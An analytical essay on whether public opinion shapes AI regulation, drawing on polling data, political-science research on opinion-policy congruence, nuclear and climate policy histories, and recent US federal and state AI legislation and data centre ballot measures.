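| Quinnipiac University, September | 42% | 29% | 13% no difference, 16% no opinion |
| AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | 39% neither, 17% other answers |
| Navigator Research, October | 32% | 23% | 44% neither or unsure |

The polls disagree partly because they offered different answers. AP-NORC let people answer that they trusted neither party, and 39% did. Quinnipiac recorded that people saw no difference between the parties only if they volunteered it. Many people who pick a party in a poll like Quinnipiac's probably don't trust it much on AI.

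On AI, Siena had Republicans two points ahead, while Quinnipiac had Democrats 13 points ahead. Neither the response options nor a more Democratic sample in Quinnipiac's poll can easily explain that gap. Democrats led on the economy by seven points in Siena's poll and six in Quinnipiac's, and on immigration by seven and three points respectively. A 15-point gap on AI alongside near agreement on the economy suggests that many people's answers about AI and the parties were non-attitudes. The September warnings and Trump's attacks on "doomers" may also have moved some voters between the polls.

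Navigator Research found the same uncertainty. On AI, 44% trusted neither party or weren't sure, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration. The parties' own positions give voters good reason to be unsure. Rothschild describes Trump as wanting to expand AI as fast as possible, other Republicans as more nuanced, and Democrats as "all over the map". On this evidence, a party cue on AI is forming but is still weak, clearest when people judge the president and weakest when they have to say what the other party would do instead.

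### Places that have already regulated

The European Union and California both have AI laws, so polls there could show whether public demand for regulation falls after a law takes effect. To measure this, pollsters need to ask the same question before and after.

In Cremaschi and colleagues' German survey from June 2023, 32% said that the EU's planned AI regulation was not strict enough. If opinion is thermostatic, that share should be smaller now that the AI Act is coming into force. But most respondents had never heard of the regulation and seem to have answered from their general worry about AI. If Germans still don't know about the Act, their answers may follow the latest news about AI, and the share asking for stricter rules could rise even while officials are enforcing the new ones.

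YouGov has a rough baseline for California. In August 2025, two months before the state passed a law on chatbots, 73% of respondents in the western states wanted more regulation of AI, compared with 71% nationwide. But only 121 westerners answered, and many of them lived outside California. A pollster would need a much larger sample of Californians to detect even a ten-point fall in support.

California's laws could have satisfied some people even though national demand has risen since then. About 12% of Americans live in California, so a 20-point fall in demand there would have lowered the national figure by only 2.4 points, and growing demand elsewhere could easily hide that.

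### If demand does fall after the first law

Suppose Congress passes an AI law in 2027 and the share of people wanting more regulation drops from 66% to 50%. Legislators who had planned a second, stricter law would find it harder to get votes for it. They would also have less public support for resisting companies that asked them to weaken the first. People who had wanted the law might be content with it and so seldom write to their representatives.

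The contents of the first law therefore matter a great deal. People react to what they notice, so a well-known law with weak rules could reduce demand for regulation as much as a strict one. If people react to AI rules as a whole, as they did to social spending, a popular law on children's chatbots might also reduce demand for tests of the most powerful models. Supporters of testing would then be better off getting it into the first law than waiting for a second.

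In the thermostatic model, time alone doesn't reduce demand for regulation, so a legislature that spends an extra year on a better law needn't expect the public to lose interest because of the delay. But if voters mainly follow party cues, a Democratic president could reduce demand in early 2029 before signing anything, because people would assume that stricter rules were on the way.

A law that expires after a few years is especially vulnerable to a fall in public demand for regulation. Congress would have to vote on renewing it when few people were asking for more regulation, partly because the law was working. A permanent law avoids this problem, but it could leave bad rules in place after the technology has changed. A fall in demand may also just mean that people have the rules they asked for.

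### The data that would decide the question

Pollsters already have most of the questions they need. Navigator and Quinnipiac ask about relative preferences, while Rasmussen and Gallup have asked questions that come closer to measuring absolute preferences. Rasmussen asked whether the government needs to regulate AI or should leave it to the market. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules.

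If opinion on AI regulation is thermostatic, a visible new law should reduce demand for more regulation but barely change support for having rules at all. If both fell, people would have turned against regulation itself. If neither fell, people might not have noticed the law. Pollsters could check this by asking whether they had heard of it and whether they thought the rules had become stricter over the past year.

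The surveys would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 66% to 61%, a pollster would need to survey about 1,450 people before the law and another 1,450 after it, plus some extra to allow for weighting. Comparing California with states that haven't regulated AI would take four samples of about 2,900 people, one before and one after the law in both California and the other states. The comparison is worth the larger samples because an AI accident in the news would affect opinion in all the states, while a Californian law should reduce demand for regulation mainly in California.

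Pollsters should also report each party's answers separately and keep asking after the next change of president. If Democrats began to ask for less regulation and Republicans for more as soon as a Democrat took office, before any rule changed, party cues would be the likely cause. If demand for regulation stayed level until a law passed and then fell most among people who had heard of the law, those people would be responding to policy.

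## Does policy follow public opinion on technical issues?

Governments have passed too few AI laws for anyone to calculate how often those laws match what people want. Political scientists have made this calculation for hundreds of other issues, and in most studies policy agrees with the majority somewhat more than half the time. Few of those issues were technical. The best-studied technical issues, such as climate policy and nuclear power, suggest that the public has more influence over whether rules become stricter than over what the rules contain.

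### Two measures that can disagree

To measure congruence, researchers check whether the policy in force is the one the majority prefers. To measure responsiveness, they usually fit a line to many proposals, places or legislators:

Y = α + βY*

Y* is the share of the public that supports a proposal, and Y is the chance that the government adopts it. The slope β is how much that chance rises with each extra percentage point of support. If politicians ignore the public, β is zero. Most of these studies compare issues or places instead of following one issue over time, so β is only a proxy for how much policy changes after opinion does.

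Policy can respond strongly to public support and still often go against the majority. Suppose a proposal's chance of adoption is always 25 percentage points lower than its public support, perhaps because changing any law is hard. Each extra point of support then raises the chance of adoption by a full point (a slope of β = 1), but a proposal that 70% of people want has only a 45% chance of becoming law.

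Matsusaka (2024), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, gives an example in which responding to a change in opinion makes policy worse. The minimum wage is $11, and people who used to want $10 now want $11. If the government raises the wage to $12, it has responded perfectly to the change but given people the wrong policy. They would have got what they want if it had kept the wage at $11.

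Matsusaka calculated both measures for 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws that later went to a referendum. Congruence was again 66%, and responsiveness was 1.08, meaning that each extra percentage point of support for a law went with a 1.08-point higher chance of a yes vote. He then compared groups of legislators, such as men and women, or members of upper and lower chambers. The more responsive group was sometimes more congruent than the other and sometimes less. High responsiveness in a state therefore doesn't show that its residents are more likely to get the laws they want.

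### How often policy matches the majority

Monroe compared majority opinion in national polls with what the US federal government then did. Lax and Phillips estimated opinion on 39 policies in each of the 50 states and checked which states had each policy. Hare and Monogan later repeated part of that work in *The democratic deficit on salient issues*. *The opinion-policy nexus in Europe and the role of political institutions* (Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov, 2018) used 20 specific questions from surveys between 1998 and 2013, such as whether to ban smoking in bars, and looked up the law in up to 31 countries at the time of each survey.

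| Study | What the researchers compared with majority opinion | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Monroe | US federal policy, 1960–1979 | 63% |
| Monroe | US federal policy, 1980–1993 | 55% |
| Lax and Phillips | 39 policies in the 50 US states | About half |
| Rasmussen and colleagues | 20 policies in 31 European countries | 63% |
| Matsusaka | Legislators' votes on 33 US state laws | 66% |

How often policy matches majority opinion varies widely by issue. In Europe, policy on sending troops to Afghanistan matched the majority in every country, but policy on putting health warnings on alcohol bottles did so in only 7% of them. Differences between countries were much less systematic, and Rasmussen and colleagues found no effect of the electoral system, the type of government or EU membership. Only the number of chambers in parliament seemed to matter, with a predicted match of 69% in countries with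 one chamber and 57% in countries with two, where a bill can fail in either chamber.

The last row of the table is hard to compare with the others because Matsusaka's sample contains only laws that legislatures passed, which leaves out popular bills that never came to a vote. Voters kept 18 of the 33 laws, so even among laws that passed, only 55% had majority support.

One of the 15 laws that voters rejected was somewhat technical. California legislators voted in 2018 to end cash bail and have courts use risk-assessment tools, many of them algorithms, to help decide whom to release before trial. Voters overturned the law in 2020. Some opponents wanted to keep bail, and others wanted to end it but distrusted the algorithms. Both groups voted no, so legislators couldn't tell from the result which part to rewrite.

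### Which issues researchers count

Most of these studies start from polls, and pollsters rarely ask about subjects that nobody is discussing. Rasmussen and colleagues chose their 20 issues because European surveys had covered them, and they acknowledge that the issues aren't a random sample. If politicians pay more attention to the public on well-known issues, studies that start from polls will overstate how closely policy follows public opinion.

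Suppose a legislature deals with 100 issues, 20 of which make the news. It follows the majority on 13 of those 20 (65%) and on 40 of the other 80 (50%). It therefore follows the majority on 53% of all issues, but a researcher who relied on polls about the 20 in the news would report 65%.

In *Democracy's Denominator*, Barabas (2016) started with hundreds of issues on the US national policy agenda from 1947 to 2000 and then looked for polls on them, rather than starting with polls. Across this broader range of issues, opinion had little or no relationship with what the government did. When he revisited earlier research, the results again depended on whether a study had started from polls or from the agenda. For many issues, pollsters had never asked about the options politicians were considering.

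This matters a good deal for technical policy, most of which belongs among the other 80. Nobody polls the public on how long a company must keep its test records. The public may have no majority preference on such a question until someone explains it, so whether policy matched the majority has no answer.

### Whose opinion policy follows

A majority might also get its way only because richer people agree with it. Gilens, a political scientist, collected polls on 1,779 proposed federal policies from 1981 to 2002. He estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether each proposal took effect within four years. He concluded that when the groups disagreed, policy responded to the affluent and barely to anyone else.

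Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reanalysed the data and argues that they can't support this conclusion. Middle-income and affluent people mostly agreed (their support had a correlation of 0.94), so it is very hard to tell which group politicians were following. Gilens therefore kept only the proposals on which the two groups being compared differed by more than ten points. Among the 723 proposals that this left for the poor and the affluent, adoption rose with support from the affluent (a slope of 0.46) but not with support from the poor (0.02).

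Enns shows that this step can hide a real response to the poor. The following numbers are invented, but they have the same pattern as the data.

| Support among the poor | Adopted, if the affluent like the proposal more | Adopted, if the poor like it more | Adopted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | No such proposals | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| 70% | No such proposals | 30% | 30% |

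Proposals do better when more poor people support them in both middle columns, but worse in the last column, which mixes the two kinds of proposal equally. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because the proposals that affluent people like more do better at any given level of support among the poor, but also have the least support among the poor.

Enns tested whether this could explain Gilens's result by generating 1,000 artificial datasets in which both groups had equal influence. Gilens's method still gave a typical slope of 0.49 for the affluent and −0.01 for the poor. When Enns adjusted the real data for the difference between the two kinds of proposal, the slopes became nearly equal, at 0.31 and 0.33.

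In other simulations he gave all the influence to one group, and the corrected methods still wrongly showed policy responding to both, because the groups' opinions are too similar to separate with these data. He therefore doesn't conclude that the poor have as much influence as the affluent. In a podcast interview with Enns, Morris describes a 2017 reanalysis by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, which found that when the middle class and the rich disagreed, each got its way about half the time.

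Gilens's *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* replied to an earlier article by Enns. The title refers to a real weakness of congruence as a measure of influence. If middle-income people get the policies they want because someone more powerful wants them too, they will stop getting them as soon as that person's interests change.

The data also can't show how much influence the very rich have. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, together earn roughly that much. The owners of large technology companies are far richer, and ordinary polls interview almost none of them.

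Enns compared the general public with organised groups, using Gilens's record of the positions of 43 prominent groups. On the same scale, support from the general public had a coefficient of 3.11, compared with 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The gap between the public and business groups could be due to chance, so both seem to matter on the kind of issue that pollsters ask about.

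### Attention and organised interests

Researchers who start from polls mostly agree that policy follows opinion more closely on salient issues. Page and Shapiro found this for the United States from 1935 to 1979, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting. Lax and Phillips found it when comparing issues across the states. Rasmussen and colleagues found it in Europe, measuring salience by each issue's share of the Financial Times's European coverage. Policy was also more likely to match larger majorities.

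Burstein reached a similar conclusion in a widely cited review, and thought public opinion still influenced policy after accounting for interest groups and parties. But he had little evidence from outside the United States. *Are policymakers responsive to public demand in climate politics?* (Schaffer, Oehl and Bernauer, 2021) reports that only four of the 47 studies he reviewed concerned Western Europe. Burstein also warned that studies could overestimate the public's influence because surveys concentrate on the issues people care about most.

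Hare and Monogan studied what happens when issues become more salient by taking seven of the health and immigration policies Lax and Phillips had studied and measuring opinion and law again in 2014. Between 2008 and 2014, New York Times coverage rose by 35% on the health policies and 26% on the immigration policies. Policy matched the majority somewhat more often by 2014, and states were more likely to switch to the majority's position when the majority was large. With data from only two points in time, they couldn't show that the extra attention caused the closer match.

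Barabas disagrees sharply, finding that policy was less likely to go the way the public wanted on the most salient issues in his data. This may be because issues leave the news once the government has given people what they asked for, while issues where somebody is blocking the majority stay there. If so, his result would mean that attention often fails to break a deadlock, not that it weakens the public's influence.

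Policy is also less likely to follow opinion on technical issues because few of them are easy issues, and more coverage can make a hard issue salient without making it easy. Hare and Monogan cite research showing that state policy follows opinion on easy issues such as the death penalty and abortion, while laws on universal health insurance, a hard issue, depended more on political elites' preferences.

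Organised interests matter most when the public wants change. In *Organized Interests and Policy Congruence*, Rasmussen, Binderkrantz and Klüver (2019) examined 160 specific policy changes that pollsters asked about in Denmark and Germany between 1998 and 2010, using news coverage to record which groups took which side. The public was more likely to get a change it wanted if most of the active groups agreed. The groups' positions made no difference when the public preferred the status quo, since most proposals fail anyway.

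Rasmussen, Binderkrantz and Klüver could count only the lobbying that journalists reported. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the lobbying that goes unreported. Culpepper studied rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which matter greatly to company managers and almost not at all to voters. Managers generally got the rules they wanted. Politicians had no votes to gain by learning the subject, so they relied on the people who already understood it, and managers sat on the committees that did much of the work. Managers have a much smaller advantage on subjects that voters follow, such as executive pay.

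Culpepper's argument implies that the public will lose influence over many technical laws before their details are settled. Voters may be paying attention when a legislature decides whether to act, but when an agency defines the terms two years later, companies are still following the issue and few voters are.

### Climate policy and data privacy

Climate policy is the technical field with the most direct evidence. Schaffer and colleagues studied the United States, Canada, Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Spain from 1995 to 2010. These countries had no comparable surveys over the period, so they estimated public opinion from statements in two newspapers per country. They took the number of statements calling for more climate protection, subtracted the number calling for less, and divided by the total number of statements. They excluded statements by members of the government because these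 might only announce policies already planned.

They then counted the national climate policies each country adopted each year, which ranged from none to 16. If the statements went from evenly balanced one year to unanimous support the next, a country would adopt about 4.5 more policies. News coverage on its own had a less consistent effect. Governments with more left-wing ministers also adopted more policies.

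The researchers repeated the analysis for six targets, including renewable energy, buildings and public transport. Calls for action on a target were associated with more policies on that target, especially when news coverage of it was also growing. This is better evidence than an overall total, because a government just following a general fashion for climate policy would have no reason to match its policies to the subjects people were discussing.

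Still, newspapers mostly quote organised groups. The statements the researchers counted included one in favour of action from the US National Academies of Science and one against it from a coalition opposing wind turbines off Cape Cod. Governments may therefore have been responding to scientists, campaigners and businesses more than to the public. The result is also based on only 89 yearly observations in six countries.

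Evidence from American states gives some support to the idea that policy follows public opinion. Schaffer and colleagues report that Bromley-Trujillo and Poe found more climate policy in states where the issue was more salient, and that salience had a stronger effect where the problem was worse. Johnson and colleagues, also studying the states, found that after governments acted, demand for environmental policy fell only where the environment had improved. This fits Wlezien's suggestion that people may judge pollution policy by its results.

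None of this shows who decided the content of the policies. Schaffer and colleagues counted a weak subsidy and a strict emissions limit as one policy each. Rasmussen and colleagues had to count partial laws, such as a smoking ban with exemptions for small bars, as either a ban or no ban. Most research on opinion and policy therefore measures the direction of policy. A country can score well on such measures while its rules achieve little. When Schaffer and colleagues wrote, the world's climate policies were still far too weak to meet the Paris agreement's temperature goal.

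In *Muddled Majority*, Bartels describes a clear case in which the public chose a policy's direction and someone else chose its design. Most Americans liked the idea of adding prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. The Bush administration added them, in a form that Bartels calls a massive giveaway to insurers. A study of congruence between opinion and policy would count this as a success. Quirk and Hinchliffe (1998) consider this normal in American history and say that elites have often responded to broad public concerns but have usually decided the specifics themselves.

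The threat of a public vote produced California's privacy law, but negotiators settled how people could enforce it. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, collected more than 600,000 signatures to put a data privacy law on the ballot. Technology companies expected it to pass and knew that legislators would find it hard to amend afterwards. The legislature offered Mactaggart a deal and passed its own privacy law within about a week, on the last day he could withdraw the measure. Californians gained the right to see, delete and stop the sale of their data. But they could mostly sue only over data breaches, while the ballot measure would have let them sue over other violations too.

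### Nuclear power in the United States

Nuclear power allows a longer test, because the public has had strong feelings about it for half a century and reactors are easy to count. At first glance, the American record suggests that public opinion stopped construction. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Afterward, support for building more plants fell, opponents outnumbered supporters through most of the 1980s, and utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades.

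But reactor orders had collapsed before the accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, a record. After 1974 they ordered only a handful each year, although polls still showed clear majorities in favour of building more. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

Slower growth in demand explains much of this. Americans' electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, which doubles it in ten years, and utilities planned their reactors expecting that to continue. After the 1973 oil crisis, it grew less than half as fast. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than 23 years, so many of the planned plants would have had no customers.

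Costs were rising too. Reactors that utilities began between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times their original estimates on average. High interest rates made every year of delay expensive, and builders often started work before finishing the design.

Public opposition contributed to the delays through the licensing rules. A utility needed one licence to build a plant and a second to run it, and opponents could demand a hearing each time. In 1971 a federal court ruled that regulators also had to weigh a plant's effects on the environment, which gave opponents more grounds to challenge a licence. Regulators kept adding safety requirements, some of which applied to plants already under construction. It is hard to say how much of the extra cost came from opponents, because regulators had engineering reasons for many of the changes and builders also made mistakes.

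After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission held up new operating licences for about a year. It then required better operator training, improved control rooms and evacuation plans for the area around each plant. Most people had come to oppose building more reactors, but more than 40 that were already under construction still opened during the following decade, and the United States generated much more nuclear power.

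The evacuation rule gave local opponents an effective way to stop a plant. In 1983, Suffolk County officials decided that people near the Shoreham plant on Long Island could not evacuate safely, and they refused to take part in an evacuation plan. New York's governor supported them. The utility finished the plant at a cost of more than $5 billion, ran it only for tests, and then agreed to sell it to the state for one dollar. Local opinion affected the outcome through a requirement that federal officials had written for a different purpose.

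Public support for nuclear energy later recovered, but it could not make new reactors profitable, and few were built. In 2005 Congress offered loan guarantees and tax credits for new plants, and by 2010 Gallup found 62% of Americans in favour of nuclear energy. Companies applied to build more than two dozen reactors. By 2024 they had completed two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, for more than twice the original estimate of about $14 billion. Cheap natural gas had made most of the others unprofitable.

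### Nuclear power in Germany

German opponents had more influence. In February 1975 local people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village near the French border, and the plant was never built. The Green party, which grew partly out of such protests, entered the national parliament in 1983. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the Social Democrats, who had supported nuclear power while in government, also decided to give it up. The two parties took office together in 1998, and their 2002 law banned new reactors and limited existing ones to about 32 years of operation.

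The ban on new plants probably changed little, because no company had started building one since 1982. But the existing plants were profitable, and the utilities fought in court over later closures, so high costs can't explain the decision to close them.

In 2010 a coalition led by Angela Merkel extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of 12 years. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Within days Merkel ordered the country's oldest reactors shut down. Less than two weeks later her party lost power in Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for more than half a century, to a coalition led by the Greens. By the summer parliament had voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

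Germany's turn against nuclear power after the Fukushima accident is one of the strongest cases of public opinion moving technical policy. The accident changed German politics without making a tsunami any more likely to hit a German reactor. Merkel, a trained physicist, said that an accident in a country as advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk, and she may well have meant it. But her government faced elections in several states that year, and it acted before its own experts had finished reviewing the reactors.

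Opinion then shifted again, and this time policy hardly changed. After Russia cut off gas supplies in 2022, the government let the last three reactors run for an extra three and a half months and closed them in April 2023. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of Germans said closing them was wrong and 34% said it was right. By then the operators had spent years preparing to close the reactors, and the Greens were in government.

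Institutions partly explain the difference between the countries. Proportional representation let German opponents of nuclear power form a party that other parties needed for a majority. American opponents had no such party, so they used hearings, lawsuits and county governments, which were better suited to delaying a plant than to setting national policy.

### Did the public's influence help?

Policy that closely follows public opinion isn't necessarily good. Yglesias notes in *Holding Politicians Accountable* that, by one survey-based measure, American policy followed opinion most closely in 2001–2004 and least closely in the mid-1960s, when Congress created Medicare. Nuclear policy must have informed support, reduce harm at an acceptable cost, and be consistent.

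There is little evidence of what well-informed Americans or Germans would have chosen, but South Korea asked its citizens in 2017. The government had promised to abandon two partly built reactors, but it let a panel of 471 citizens decide. They studied material from both sides for about a month and then met for three days. At the start, 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. At the end, almost 60% wanted to finish them, though 53% wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. Informed people can evidently want to rely less on a technology but reject an abrupt way of doing so. Germans might have reached a different balance.

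Judged by harm, the American safety rules after Three Mile Island look better than the German closures. Around 1980 a typical American reactor shut down unexpectedly several times a year, and by the late 1990s it did so less than once a year. The industry deserves part of the credit, because it set up its own inspection body and earned more when its plants kept running. In Germany, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that coal plants had replaced much of the lost nuclear power and that the resulting pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. But the closures also removed a small risk of a very large accident and stopped more nuclear waste from building up. People disagree about how much these benefits are worth, but they would have to be large to outweigh the deaths from coal.

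Germany's policy was also inconsistent. The government adopted a nuclear phase-out in 2002, loosened it in 2010 and tightened it again within months, and in 2021 it agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation. Keeping the 2002 schedule would have honored the promise to opponents of nuclear power and avoided most of that compensation. The American safety rules lasted, but regulators changed requirements during construction, which made it hard to predict what a plant would cost.

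European policy on genetically modified crops followed public opinion more steadily, though only where the public could see the result. Surveys have repeatedly found that more Europeans oppose such foods than support them. The European Union approved no new modified crops from 1998 to 2004, then required labels on food containing them, and in 2015 allowed each country to ban their cultivation, which more than half did. European farmers grow very little of them today. Yet Europe imports large quantities of modified soya for animal feed, and shops can sell the resulting meat, milk and eggs without a label. This exemption spares livestock farmers a large cost, and most shoppers have no way of noticing it. The restrictions have lasted, but their health benefit is probably small, because major scientific reviews have found no evidence that approved modified foods are less safe than conventional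 ones.

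## Has public opinion changed AI policy so far?

It is hard to show that public opinion changed any single decision on AI, because a governor, a company or a campaign group usually wanted the same outcome as the majority of the public. In some cases, the influence of these actors explains less of the decision, so public opinion may have mattered more.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed President Trump's bill to cut taxes and spending. One clause would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems (quoted in Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site). Few voters knew the clause existed. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about it either and would have voted no if she had.

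Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% of voters, when told about the clause, opposed putting it in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group focused on children's use of technology, was campaigning against the clause, and some of its questions were loaded. For example, 81% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

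A plainer question got a similar answer in June. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, 55% of 763 people who had voted in 2024 opposed a ten-year block on state regulation, 18% supported it and 27% weren't sure. But the question left out the supporters' main argument, that conflicting state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. Mentioning this might have reduced opposition, since Politico's respondents split when asked about falling behind.

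The public had powerful allies in opposing the clause. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among its opponents. The clause would have taken away these officials' power to regulate AI. Senate rules keep most provisions unrelated to the budget out of budget bills, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the clause to withhold grants from states that regulated AI. Axios (2025) reports that this backfired, because opponents warned that states could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme as well as the $500 million set aside for AI. The clause's supporters included the Trump administration and investors such as Marc Andreessen, whose lobbying is described in Accounting Today's *Senate strikes AI provision from tax bill*.

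On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Shortly before, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the clause's loudest Republican critic, had agreed to a five-year version that exempted some laws, including those protecting children and musicians. Cruz told reporters that this version could have "passed easily" if she had not withdrawn her support, according to the Associated Press in Sentinel Colorado (2025). He had an interest in saying so, but he may have been right, since Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats.

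Blackburn's concerns were specific to Tennessee. She feared that the original clause would block the state's Elvis Act, which bans people from using AI to mimic a musician's voice without consent. She backed out of the compromise, a five-year pause with exemptions, after campaigners argued that a loophole would still put Tennessee's protections for artists and children at risk. None of these polls had asked about such a pause, so they can't explain why she rejected it.

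Public opinion probably mattered earlier, by making it safe for Republicans to oppose a president from their own party. If Republican voters had favoured the clause by three to one, the governors would still have wanted to keep their powers, but fewer would have signed a public letter. There is a fairly good case that public opinion helped block the moratorium, although state officials might have blocked it alone.

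### What later versions offered in return

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. This time they wanted to use the annual defence bill. In an Institute for Family Studies poll, 57% of voters opposed that plan and 19% supported it, almost the same result as in June. Congress passed the defence bill without the provision.

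In December, Trump used an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws they found too burdensome. The funding restriction closely resembles what the Senate had rejected. Opponents could stop a bill in Congress by winning over a few nervous legislators, but Trump didn't need legislators' votes to issue an order, and he could not run for another term.

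In 2026, proposals to override state laws began to include federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. In September, senators were discussing a stronger bill, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

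| Proposal | Limit on state laws | What supporters offered in return |
|---|---|---|
| House clause, May 2025 | Ten years | Nothing |
| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise, June 2025 | Five years | Exemptions for some state laws |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Three years | Federal audits twice a year |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Would override them, terms unpublished | A duty to design against catastrophic risks, and a government power to block unsafe models |

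Public opposition to a ban with nothing in return may have helped to increase what Republicans offered for one. But a bill outside the budget process normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans had to offer Democrats something regardless of public opinion. AI systems had also become more capable, and more senators may have come to worry about them. Even the offer of audits didn't satisfy House Democrats, who rejected Trahan's draft within hours.

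The senators disagreed mainly over who should run the safety tests. Pollsters had asked a similar question, and in July *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that both parties' voters supported a federal AI agency and a test designed by the government. Senators would have reason to treat that result cautiously, because people in the conjoint experiment began with almost no preference between government and companies.

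### Three state laws and where their clauses came from

With the moratorium gone, states kept passing AI laws. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which puts its main duties on companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same revenue threshold but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires annual independent audits from 2028. No state had required these before, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

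All three laws move in the direction most people wanted. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues found in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 58% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, agreed in April 2025 that the government should strictly regulate AI. The laws match public opinion on particular rules much less closely.

| What people supported in polls | Closest requirement in the three laws |
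|---|---|
| Safety testing before release (AI Policy Institute, at least 59%) | Companies describe their own testing, and no model has to pass a state test |
| Independent safety standards (Quinnipiac University Poll, 86%) | Yearly audits in Illinois |
| A guaranteed off switch (AI Policy Institute, 86%) | None |

These polls date from 2026, so California's legislators couldn't have followed them, but in 2024 the legislature had already passed a bill closer to what the polls describe. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Polls for the bill's supporters found majorities in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, got the opposite result by asking about fines for small start-ups.

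Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. In YouGov's national surveys, demand for more AI regulation hardly changed over that year, so it can't explain why he treated the two bills differently. SB 53 required much less of companies, and Anthropic, one of the developers it covered, had endorsed it.

The requirement to publish a safety framework came from researchers and companies. In September 2023, a research group now called METR proposed that developers set out in advance which dangerous abilities would make them add safeguards or stop. Anthropic adopted such a policy that month, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks. California then made this a legal duty for the largest developers.

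Incident reporting entered the law on the advice of a group of academics whom Newsom consulted after his veto. In June 2025, they recommended a system for reporting AI incidents, partly because such systems had worked in fields like aviation. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, then expanded SB 53 to follow their report. For a time, his bill also required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote.

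New York's law changed in the same way. The legislature passed a version that barred companies from releasing a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was probably the clause closest to what the public says it wants. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and replace much of the text with wording close to California's.

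Public opinion may be why Newsom looked for a replacement for the bill he vetoed, and it made signing the laws politically safer for all three governors. There is little sign that it influenced what the laws require.

### Voting on data centres

Public opinion clearly mattered on 3 November 2026, when voters decided some policies on data centres directly. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that 40 went against the industry. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

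The results also fit the polls, in which few people wanted a data centre in their community. But the country is less united than 40 out of 41 suggests, because campaigners usually put a measure on the ballot where they expect to win, and a town that welcomes a data centre has little reason to hold a vote on stopping it.

These restrictions on data centres regulate buildings and land, so they generally apply whether the computers inside train a powerful model or store photographs. A company that satisfies the town about water, noise and electricity can train any model it likes there. The measures were well designed for the many opponents who were worried about those local effects.

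The measures could still slow AI down if they keep enough computers from being built. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. That forecast presumably includes action by state governments, since 41 local measures probably couldn't cover that much. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but a shortage of computers would slow a hospital's scheduling software as well as the most dangerous research. The companies would decide which projects had to wait, and they could also build elsewhere.

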